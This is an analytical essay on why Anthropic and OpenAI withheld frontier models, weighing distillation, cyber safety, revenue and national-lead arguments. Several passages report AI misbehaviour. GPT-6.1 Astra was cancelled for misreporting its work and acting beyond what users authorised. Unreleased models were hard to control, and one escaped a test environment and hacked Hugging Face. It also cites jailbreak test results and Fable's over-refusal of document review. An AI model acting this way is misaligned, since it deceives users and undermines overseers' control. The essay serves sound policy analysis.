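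Anthropic gave consistent reasons for the restriction and the June release. Axios notes that the company had said from the start that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it was more confident in its safeguards.

### Other reasons to restrict Mythos

A week after the April announcement, The Economist described three ways AI companies gain from restricting their models. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) accepts that safety is one of their concerns but argues that they have others.

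Limiting a model to selected customers helps protect it from distillation. It also relieves a shortage of computing power. Anthropic had recently limited how much customers could use Claude at certain times, and a closed list would let it add customers only as capacity allowed. Restricting access also gives the model's owner commercial leverage. Applications such as Cursor let customers switch easily between companies' models, but their makers can't build on a model they have no access to. Some customers may then choose the owner's tools, such as Claude Code.

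These are benefits, and a company can enjoy a benefit that played no part in its decision. Each explanation does, however, lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Who should get the model first | What should end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Organisations that maintain important software | Safeguards that block attacks, or enough time to repair flaws |
| Scarce computing capacity | The customers who pay most | More capacity, or a model that costs less to run |
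| Protection from distillation | Organisations unlikely to train on the outputs | Better defences against distillation |
| Commercial leverage | Users of Anthropic's own products | Perhaps nothing, or a release limited to those products |

The choice of partners best fits cyber defence as the reason for withholding the model. A company trying to keep its outputs from every competitor would hardly have invited Google or Nvidia, which both train their own models. The choice is weaker evidence that Anthropic was not trying to keep outputs from Chinese competitors, which it has accused of distillation most often and which were not among the partners. Partners under contract are also less likely to distil a model secretly than people using false accounts.

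Anthropic's treatment of its other models suggests that the risk of distillation was not a sufficient reason to restrict a model. It had complained publicly about large distillation campaigns in February, yet it put Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on general release between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. It later said that distillers were targeting its Opus models during those months. Perhaps Anthropic thought it had more to lose with Mythos Preview, which was a much larger step forward. WaveSpeed reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The risk of distillation could have added to the case for restricting Mythos Preview, even if it was not enough to restrict an ordinary model.

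#### Price and capacity

Mythos Preview's price, five times that of Opus 4.6, fits several explanations for holding the model back. The Economist took the price as a sign that the model was expensive to run, which supports the capacity explanation. But a company can also charge more because its product is scarce and in demand, and a high price makes distillation more expensive.

Mythos Preview's price would not have been much of a barrier to distillation. At Fable 5's price, a dataset the size of the one used to distill R1 into smaller models would cost $200,000. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts Fable 5 at around half the price of Mythos Preview, so the same data from Mythos Preview would have cost about $400,000, which a large competitor could easily pay.

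Capacity was still short when Fable 5 came out. The Decoder reports that subscribers could use it at no extra cost until June 22 and would then need to buy credits, and that Anthropic planned to return it to ordinary subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Capacity was therefore likely a constraint in April too. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays a theory that new computing deals made the June release possible, but offers no direct evidence.

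But the June launch also shows that Anthropic could limit use of a large model by charging for it. A shortage of capacity would not explain why it restricted Mythos Preview's users to cybersecurity work. It also would not explain why Mythos 5 stayed closed while Fable 5 was public, since the two have the same weights and should cost about the same to run.

Distillation doesn't explain that difference well either. A distiller shut out of Mythos 5 could collect answers from the same weights through Fable 5 in most subjects, as long as its requests got past the distillation classifier. Mythos 5 differs for users mainly in that it helps with sensitive work in cybersecurity or biology, which Fable 5 doesn't. This strongly supports Anthropic's explanation of the restrictions since June, but is less informative about the period from April to June, when no public version existed.

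#### The distillation classifier

Anthropic introduced its distillation classifier with the public release of Fable 5, alongside its cyber and biology classifiers. Because it introduced all three together, we can't tell from the timing which one it had been waiting for. A company that had withheld a model because of distillation would probably add a distillation classifier before releasing it, but so would a company that had withheld the model only because of cyberattacks, since it would still prefer not to give competitors free training data.

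#### Leverage over customers

The leverage explanation fits least well with how Anthropic sold Fable 5. Developers could use it through the API from the first day, while Anthropic limited how long its own subscribers could use it for free. A company trying to draw customers away from applications like Cursor would have done the opposite.

The incentive to withhold models may still grow. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that AI companies could build the best software products by keeping their strongest models to themselves, though this would probably destroy their API revenue. Stratechery expects Anthropic to restrict its API over time and to justify this as a safety measure. It considers Anthropic sincere in its safety arguments, which also suit its business.

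Other commercial interests favour release. Stratechery considers real-world use one of the best sources of data for improving models, and a withheld model produces much less of it. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. A company preparing to list has good reason to show investors a new product, but this doesn't prove that the filing affected the release date.

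Restricting a model can also serve as marketing. The Economist describes an Asian bank whose board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access to Mythos. Anthropic would have got this publicity whatever its motive for restricting the model.

The evidence best fits Anthropic's cybersecurity explanation, though limited capacity probably contributed. Withholding release also protected against distillation, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that this was the deciding reason.

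### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a contractor's systems.

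On April 23, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that the group still had access and was not using the model for cyberattacks. About 40 companies had legitimate access at the time. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune he was not surprised that the model had got out so quickly. Every partner and contractor adds people and systems through which an outsider might get in.

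A leak of this size is more useful to a hacker than to a distiller. One person with access can look for a serious software flaw, while distillation usually takes many answers. If five people had each collected 1,000 answers a day for those two weeks, they would have had 70,000, less than a tenth of the 800,000 solutions DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. They could have collected more with automated requests, but heavy traffic is easier to notice. Restricted release may therefore protect better against distillation than against misuse, even if its purpose is to prevent misuse.

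The incident also weakens some of the evidence that restriction stops distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If it learned about the forum group only from Bloomberg, as its reply suggests, it may have missed other users.

### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has more often held back a model's dangerous skills than the whole model. A month after launching the ordinary GPT-5.4, it announced a cybersecurity version on April 14 and offered it to vetted users, The Economist reports. With GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved only the full cyber capabilities for selected testers.

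This arrangement fits OpenAI's stated concern about cyberattacks. It does little to prevent distillation in other subjects, because a follower can start collecting answers about mathematics or ordinary programming as soon as the general version is available. A company mainly worried about distillation would have had reason to delay that version too.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of withholding, because OpenAI cancelled the whole release. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but on September 28 it confirmed the cancellation and gave no new date. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at completing tasks without human help. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters, adds that OpenAI had designed it for ChatGPT and its programming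 tool Codex.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model does what people want. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives details from the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went beyond what they had authorised. In some cases it tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

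Jain described a trade-off behind these results. Developers want a model to stay within its limits but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than its predecessor, but OpenAI decided it did not meet the company's safety standard. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that gives the same general reason.

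The timing makes this explanation more believable, because the announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products and competes with Anthropic for customers. But OpenAI still had new models to sell after the cancellation. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

A fault in GPT-6.1 would explain its cancellation better than a fear of distillation would. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which followers could also distil, and released the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6.2 Astra had stronger protection for its reasoning traces, but OpenAI had not cited the lack of it as a reason for cancelling GPT-6.1. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the cancellation kept GPT-6.1's outputs from followers.

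### Withheld models as teachers

A company that cancels a release can still use the model. It could return to the base model, the version produced by pre-training, and repeat the later training in a way that avoids the faults. It could also use the finished model to write training data for later models.

OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra are unclear. Reporter.gr says the company will concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable, but doesn't say what will happen to GPT-6.1's weights. GPT-6.2 Astra might share a base model with GPT-6.1 or have been trained on its outputs, but the coverage of the cancellation doesn't confirm either. A student model trained on GPT-6.1's reports about its work could learn to misdescribe its own, so OpenAI would need to compare those reports with records of what GPT-6.1 had done.

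Anthropic has disclosed slightly more about its training data. Its system cards for Mythos Preview and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list synthetic data generated by other models, but they don't name those models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview helped train Fable 5 or the Opus models that Anthropic sold in the meantime. The only contribution to later models that Anthropic has announced is to their safety. It said in April that it would use what it learned from testing Mythos Preview to decide how to release future models and which safeguards to give them.

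## The case for withholding, premise by premise

The full argument for withholding a frontier model because of distillation has five premises:

1. A released frontier model raises the level that followers can reach. Students have taken over much of their teachers' skill in mathematics and programming, though less of their factual knowledge.
2. Followers will use it. Elon Musk admitted that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's technology, and Anthropic's accounts make it very likely that several Chinese companies trained on Claude's answers.
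3. Milder protections leave much of this open. Hidden reasoning, classifiers and account checks make distillation slower and more expensive, but none of them reliably stops it.
4. Holding the model back lengthens the followers' lag. Each month of holding adds about a month, until followers would have caught up by other means or a competitor releases a comparable model.
5. The gain from the longer lag exceeds the cost of withholding.

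The first four premises are mostly questions of fact. The fifth depends on what the developer or its government hopes to gain, which could be safety, revenue or a national lead in AI. A policy that serves one of these aims can harm another, so each aim needs its own assessment.

### Safety

The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models keep strong programming abilities but learn little or none of their teacher's safety training. A likely reason is that a follower distilling a model for its skills chooses which prompts to send and which answers to keep. A refusal is useless for teaching programming, so the follower will usually discard it, and the student is trained on few refusals.

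Tests of Chinese models fit this account. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusal training. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The essay also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

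These tests compared finished models, so they don't show that distillation caused the difference. Developers can neglect refusal training even if they don't distil, and those that do distil can add refusal training themselves. But if a developer publishes the weights, other people can remove its safeguards. The safety argument is therefore strongest against followers that publish weights or do little safety work, and weaker against a competitor that adds good safeguards and keeps its model closed.

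A longer lag also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, the Firefox team fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as its monthly average for 2025. At that rate, two months of work would equal more than three years at the old pace. The repairs then take more time to reach users, and GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from patches that users had not yet received.

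The Firefox team made these repairs because it had the model. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, the team would have gained time but no new way to use that time. Even the restricted release left out most defenders, since only about 40 companies had access in April. Repairs by those companies can also protect other people, such as everyone who uses Firefox. A hospital that depends on old, specialised software benefits much less, because probably none of those companies is checking it.

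Withholding also shuts out independent researchers who want to study a model or use it for safety work. *Model access for third-parties* lists five barriers such researchers may face, in expected order of severity: non-release, late release, safeguards, cost, and the lack of tools such as fine-tuning. A release with strict safeguards removes only some of these barriers. In the comments on the post, one researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems calls cyber safeguards "a huge issue", even on Claude Opus 4.8. Another, who works on AI strategy, found that Fable often refused to help review documents.

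A developer can make exceptions for researchers it trusts. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards. But according to another comment, Apollo Research, which also tests models for dangerous behaviour, could not use Fable without its restrictions on AI research. The developer decides who gets an exception, so outsiders can't count on one.

The safety benefit also shrinks if a competitor releases an equally capable model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. If he was right, Chinese developers would reach that level less than nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, even if Anthropic never released it. Defenders can do a lot in that time, but only if they have access to the model.

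Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop it from causing harm while its developer uses it. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July, an unreleased OpenAI model was among those that escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

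The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days, which would reverse the usual order of internal use and release. As AdamYedidia (2026) summarises it in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, the reasoning is that using a model to create a more powerful one is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doubts it can release a model safely has even less reason to use it for AI research.

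This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. A model that would give hackers too much help may still do what its own developer asks, so it could be unsafe to sell but fairly safe to use internally. Patel's rule makes more sense for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled because the model itself misbehaved. AdamYedidia supports the rule but doubts that a period of trouble-free public use would be strong evidence that a model can safely help build its successor.

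### Revenue

A developer that has spent heavily on a model wants to recover the money before others can sell something similar. Withholding the model delays the developer's own sales as well as the point at which followers reach the model's level, so it may not help.

With the earlier values, a follower needs three months to distil a released model into a near-equal one. By its own efforts it would have a near-equal model 6.6 months after the leader finishes, which is its independent lag of 9 months less the 2.4 months it saves by aiming 3 points lower. In the symbols of the lag formula, the developer has the market to itself for:

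exclusive period = min(p, L₀ − d/g − w)

If the result is negative, there is no exclusive period. All figures in the table are in months, and the first three columns count from the day the leader finishes its model:

| Sales begin | Follower has a near-equal model | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 6.6 | 6.6 | 0 |

Full withholding delays the period when the developer has the market to itself but doesn't lengthen it, and a long hold shortens it. If each month of that period is worth $100 million, the developer earns $300 million from it with no hold or a two-month hold, but only $160 million with a five-month hold. Delaying every model by the same amount doesn't help, because each new model and the student that competes with it then reach the market equally late.

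Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can lose a lot by withholding a model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In its prospectus, the company also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue. Amodei had reason to emphasise the sacrifice, since he was defending the company's commitment to safety, but the prospectus warning is harder to dismiss because a false statement there can have legal consequences.

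Selling only to vetted customers makes more commercial sense. Sales can begin at once, and if none of the customers distils the model or leaks its answers, followers have to catch up on their own. In the example, this extends the exclusive period from 3 months to 6.6. The developer then earns more over those 6.6 months than it would from 3 months of public sales, provided vetted customers bring in at least 45% as much per month as the general public would. The comparison leaves out earnings after competitors arrive, and counting them would favour public release. It also assumes that no other company has a comparable model to sell.

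A developer can also justify the expense of a private model by using it to speed up work on the next one. AdamYedidia quotes Patel's account of a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that about a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic has not confirmed these estimates.

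However, a developer can sell a model while also using it internally. Internal use is a reason to withhold the model only if serving customers would take computing power away from research. By the letter's figures, customers use less than 30% of Anthropic's computing power. Moving a third of that to internal work would increase internal computing power by at most 14%, and the company would lose whatever those customers paid. That could still be worthwhile if the next model is valuable enough, but then the main benefit of withholding would be faster research, and preventing distillation would be a side benefit.

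### A national lead

People who want to keep the United States ahead of China care less about which company makes the sales. Anthropic's *2028* describes two possible futures. In the first, the American government restricts China's access to chips, disrupts distillation and promotes American AI, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. If an American company then makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them widely in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap versions abroad.

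Anthropic argues that a large lead would let democracies set the rules for AI and would reduce the pressure to release models before testing them properly. It uses the two futures to support particular policies but assigns no probability to either future. It also stands to gain from measures that weaken its Chinese competitors.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research group Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats distillation as a threat to national security. CNAS points out that when a Chinese developer uses an American model to generate its training data, the work runs on American computers, which leaves the developer's own scarce chips free for other tasks. Once one Chinese company has distilled a skill, others can distil it from that company's model. CNAS also says that Chinese security agencies and armed forces already use models from DeepSeek and other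 developers.

CNAS acknowledges that nobody can directly measure how much distillation has helped China. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would cost an outsider hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which may reflect distillation, but their developers may also have given priority to the more useful skills. CNAS still considers the evidence sufficient to act on, partly because Chinese companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if their distillation campaigns were not working.

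The most specific estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, comes from IFP, another American policy group. IFP found that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimated that distillation lets China make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. The figure is uncertain because it uses past trends to convert computing power into time and relies on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's with R1.

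If IFP is right, stopping distillation completely would bring the American lead only to the lower end of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. With an independent lag of 13 months and the earlier assumptions about distillation, the leader would have to withhold each model for 7.6 months to get the full effect through withholding alone, and every other developer with a comparable model would have to do the same.

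ChinaTalk is more optimistic about shorter delays. If American developers held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older, so the true gap would probably stay the same or grow. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) explain that today's gap can't show how a delay would affect it, because some Chinese capability comes from China's own talent, data and chips, and some from American models, smuggled chips and other outside help. A slower flow of American models would affect only the second part.

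Anthropic wants to deny Chinese developers access to frontier models, and CNAS recommends sharing warnings between companies and sanctioning distillers and the services that resell model access to them. Neither recommends keeping the models from ordinary American customers. General withholding would work against part of Anthropic's plan, because Anthropic also measures the competition by how widely each country's economy uses AI and how much AI the country sells abroad.

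The United States may be able to lengthen its lead in other ways. A contributor to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* thinks the country probably can't fully stop distillation and should instead cut China off from American computing power, which Chinese developers need for the rest of their training. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that chip restrictions and better defences against distillation could extend the lead from between three and six months to about nine. The gain would equal that from withholding models for three to six months, but Americans would keep access to them. The estimate is tentative and relies partly on unconfirmed reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases.

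#### How large a lead is enough

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down for safety only by as much as they lead. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody had a clear answer and that American policies seem to assume the larger, the better. Without a target, supporters of withholding can always claim that another month of lead outweighs the downsides of withholding, and no measurement of the lead could prove them wrong.

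Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate committee that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow so closely. She said measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example if they restricted how American companies offer their products. Withholding a model from all customers is the most extreme such restriction.

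Toner also described thefts that withholding would not have prevented. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about its technology. A former Google employee was convicted in January 2026 of stealing material that included details of the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. A withheld model is also at risk of theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

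#### Defenders of open models

Defenders of open models worry that protecting a national lead would hurt Western academics and small companies. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that hasty laws against distillation could make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models, which many of them depend on. He thinks it would take at least six months to build American replacements that people adopt. If American developers also withheld their best models, these users would have even fewer good alternatives.

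Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including David Sacks, say the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei replies that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. He is right about open weights, but that doesn't show that a closed model with safeguards should stay private.

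Lambert also relays the writer Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may help the leaders in the long run. Chinese companies that rely on American models may never learn the methods they would need to overtake the American companies, and cutting off their access could force them to learn. Xu probably overstates their dependence, because companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu already do extensive reinforcement learning of their own. But a hold that puts a follower six months behind could still lead it to invest more in its own research, which would reduce the benefit of later holds.

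#### Hidden models and concentrated power

A lead that depends on hidden models also concentrates power in the companies that own them. Anthropic's *2028* warns that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first access to its hacking skills. An American company with no legal duty to tell anyone about such a model would gain the same advantage by having it first. The advantage grows if the company also uses the model to build a better one.

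Internal models are already noticeably ahead of public ones. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates from a METR chart that, between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index. If that index rises as fast as Epoch AI's, the gap is about four months, which is within the earlier guess of three to six months.

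Patel expects the gap to grow. Once new models can replace office workers, each release could provoke the public and the government, while private research would attract less attention. A company may also expect to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling today's models. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* thinks a company could eventually restrict its best models to a shrinking group of its own employees.

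Governments may know little about these models. Toner notes that government and its closest contractors developed earlier technologies of this strategic importance, but private companies are developing frontier AI, and they decide for themselves what to disclose. She wants the companies to share test results, the goals they train models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and data on how far AI is automating AI research. She also wants legal protection for whistleblowers. Little of the information she asks for overlaps with the trade secrets a competitor would want, so a company can withhold a model and still tell the government what the model can do.

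### Two imagined situations

Which premise is weakest depends on how close the developer's competitors are. Suppose a single developer is so far ahead that followers would need 12 months to reach its level without its outputs, but could distil a released model in three months. The first, second and fourth premises then hold. The third also holds unless the developer's safeguards work much better than those of 2026. If the developer releases the model immediately, followers are 5.4 months behind. Each month it withholds the model adds a month to that lead, up to 6.6 months of withholding.

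In this situation, the safety argument can succeed if the developer gives the model to defenders or uses it to find and report flaws. If the developer does neither, the fifth premise fails, because the delay does little more than postpone the danger. The commercial argument for full withholding also fails at the fifth premise, because the developer gets three months of exclusive sales whether it releases the model immediately or six months later. Selling only to vetted customers could extend the period of exclusive sales to 9.6 months.

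The strategic argument is strongest here, because a single company's decision can preserve most of a year's lead. The danger of concentrated power is also greatest here, because nobody else has a comparable model they could use to check the company's claims or limit its influence. The fifth premise probably fails for the strategic argument too, unless outsiders can inspect the model and how the company uses it.

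Suppose three developers are within a month of one another. The first premise fails for the leader's two close competitors, which would match its model through their own work before they could finish distilling it. The fourth premise fails for followers further behind if the leader withholds its model for more than a month, because they can distil a competitor's model instead. Withholding therefore raises their lag from 5.4 months to at most 6.4, however long it continues.

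All three versions of the argument are then weak. Defenders and the country gain at most a month, while the developer loses the one month when it could have been the only seller. If all three developers withheld their models together, the fourth premise would hold again. But Toner reports that, because of competition law, company lawyers already advise limiting even the exchange of information about distillation, so an agreement to delay sales would carry more legal risk. A government could order the delay instead, as long as it had authority over all three companies.

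The market in late 2026 is closer to the second situation. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones.

### Partial policies

A developer can choose a policy that falls between immediate release and complete secrecy. The table shows how many months behind followers would be under each policy. It uses the same assumptions as the two imagined situations, including an independent lag of 12 months, and also assumes that vetted access never leaks or becomes public.

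| Policy | Sole leader | One of three developers acts alone | All three act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Two-month delay | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Vetted access only | 12.0 | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| Licensed distillation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Public reporting with immediate release | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

#### A short fixed delay

A fixed delay gives the developer time to test and fix the model, and lets customers and investors know when to expect it. On November 30, Anthropic instead put off the general release of some frontier models until it has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. This ties the delay to its purpose, but leaves Anthropic to judge when the systems are good enough. Tech Trenches similarly complains that when Anthropic postponed training its next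 model, outsiders couldn't verify the original date or the reasons for the new one.

A delay in public release doesn't stop the developer from using the model for its own research. Amodei has therefore also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about one, because researchers could continue with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

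Delaying a model's release extends the developer's lead by slowing followers, while delaying its internal use shrinks the lead by slowing the developer. Patel's version would shrink the lead the most, because followers could start distilling the new model 90 days before its developer could use it to build the next one. That is a serious drawback for anyone who values the lead, but a benefit for those who fear that one company will get too far ahead.

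#### Vetted access

Of the options that still let some people use the model, vetted access can delay followers the most. It suits the safety argument because the developer can choose the organisations best placed to repair widely used software. It also brings in some revenue. The main difficulty is deciding who qualifies. *Model access for third-parties* suggests including independent evaluators, academics and groups working on defence. According to its comments, OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations apply for fewer cybersecurity restrictions. One commenter knew of no similar scheme for research on AI itself.

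A vetting scheme also has to cover every route to the model. According to CNAS, requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service go to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore miss signs of distillation that it would notice on its own service. Resellers are another route. CNAS found that the largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales. A vetted customer could also resell access unless someone checks its use.

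#### Licensed distillation

A developer could also sell permission to distil its model, which OpenAI has already allowed in a limited form. A broader licence could require the buyer to add safeguards, limit which skills the buyer distils, and forbid publishing the student's weights. This would help small companies and academics, who now have to guess whether a developer will enforce its terms of use.

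Licensing would do little to stop the companies that American developers worry about most. A company that already hides its identity to avoid a ban could also avoid the fee, so the table shows no increase in the lag. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, has a setting that limits users to models whose owners permit distillation, but CNAS points out that users must turn it on. Licensing therefore suits the commercial argument best, because it earns money from followers who are willing to pay.

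#### Public reporting on unreleased models

Reporting on a model gives followers no answers to train on, so a developer can combine it with any of the other policies, including full withholding. Of these policies, reporting most directly addresses the concern about hidden power. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models during training and internal use. Under the terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports.

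OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These protections are useful, but thezvi notes that the agreement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI still chooses which models and records the assessors see.

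Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by giving evaluators access similar to an employee's and letting regulators block both the sale and the internal use of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A sole leader could then keep its model from followers without being the only judge of whether the model was safe to use.
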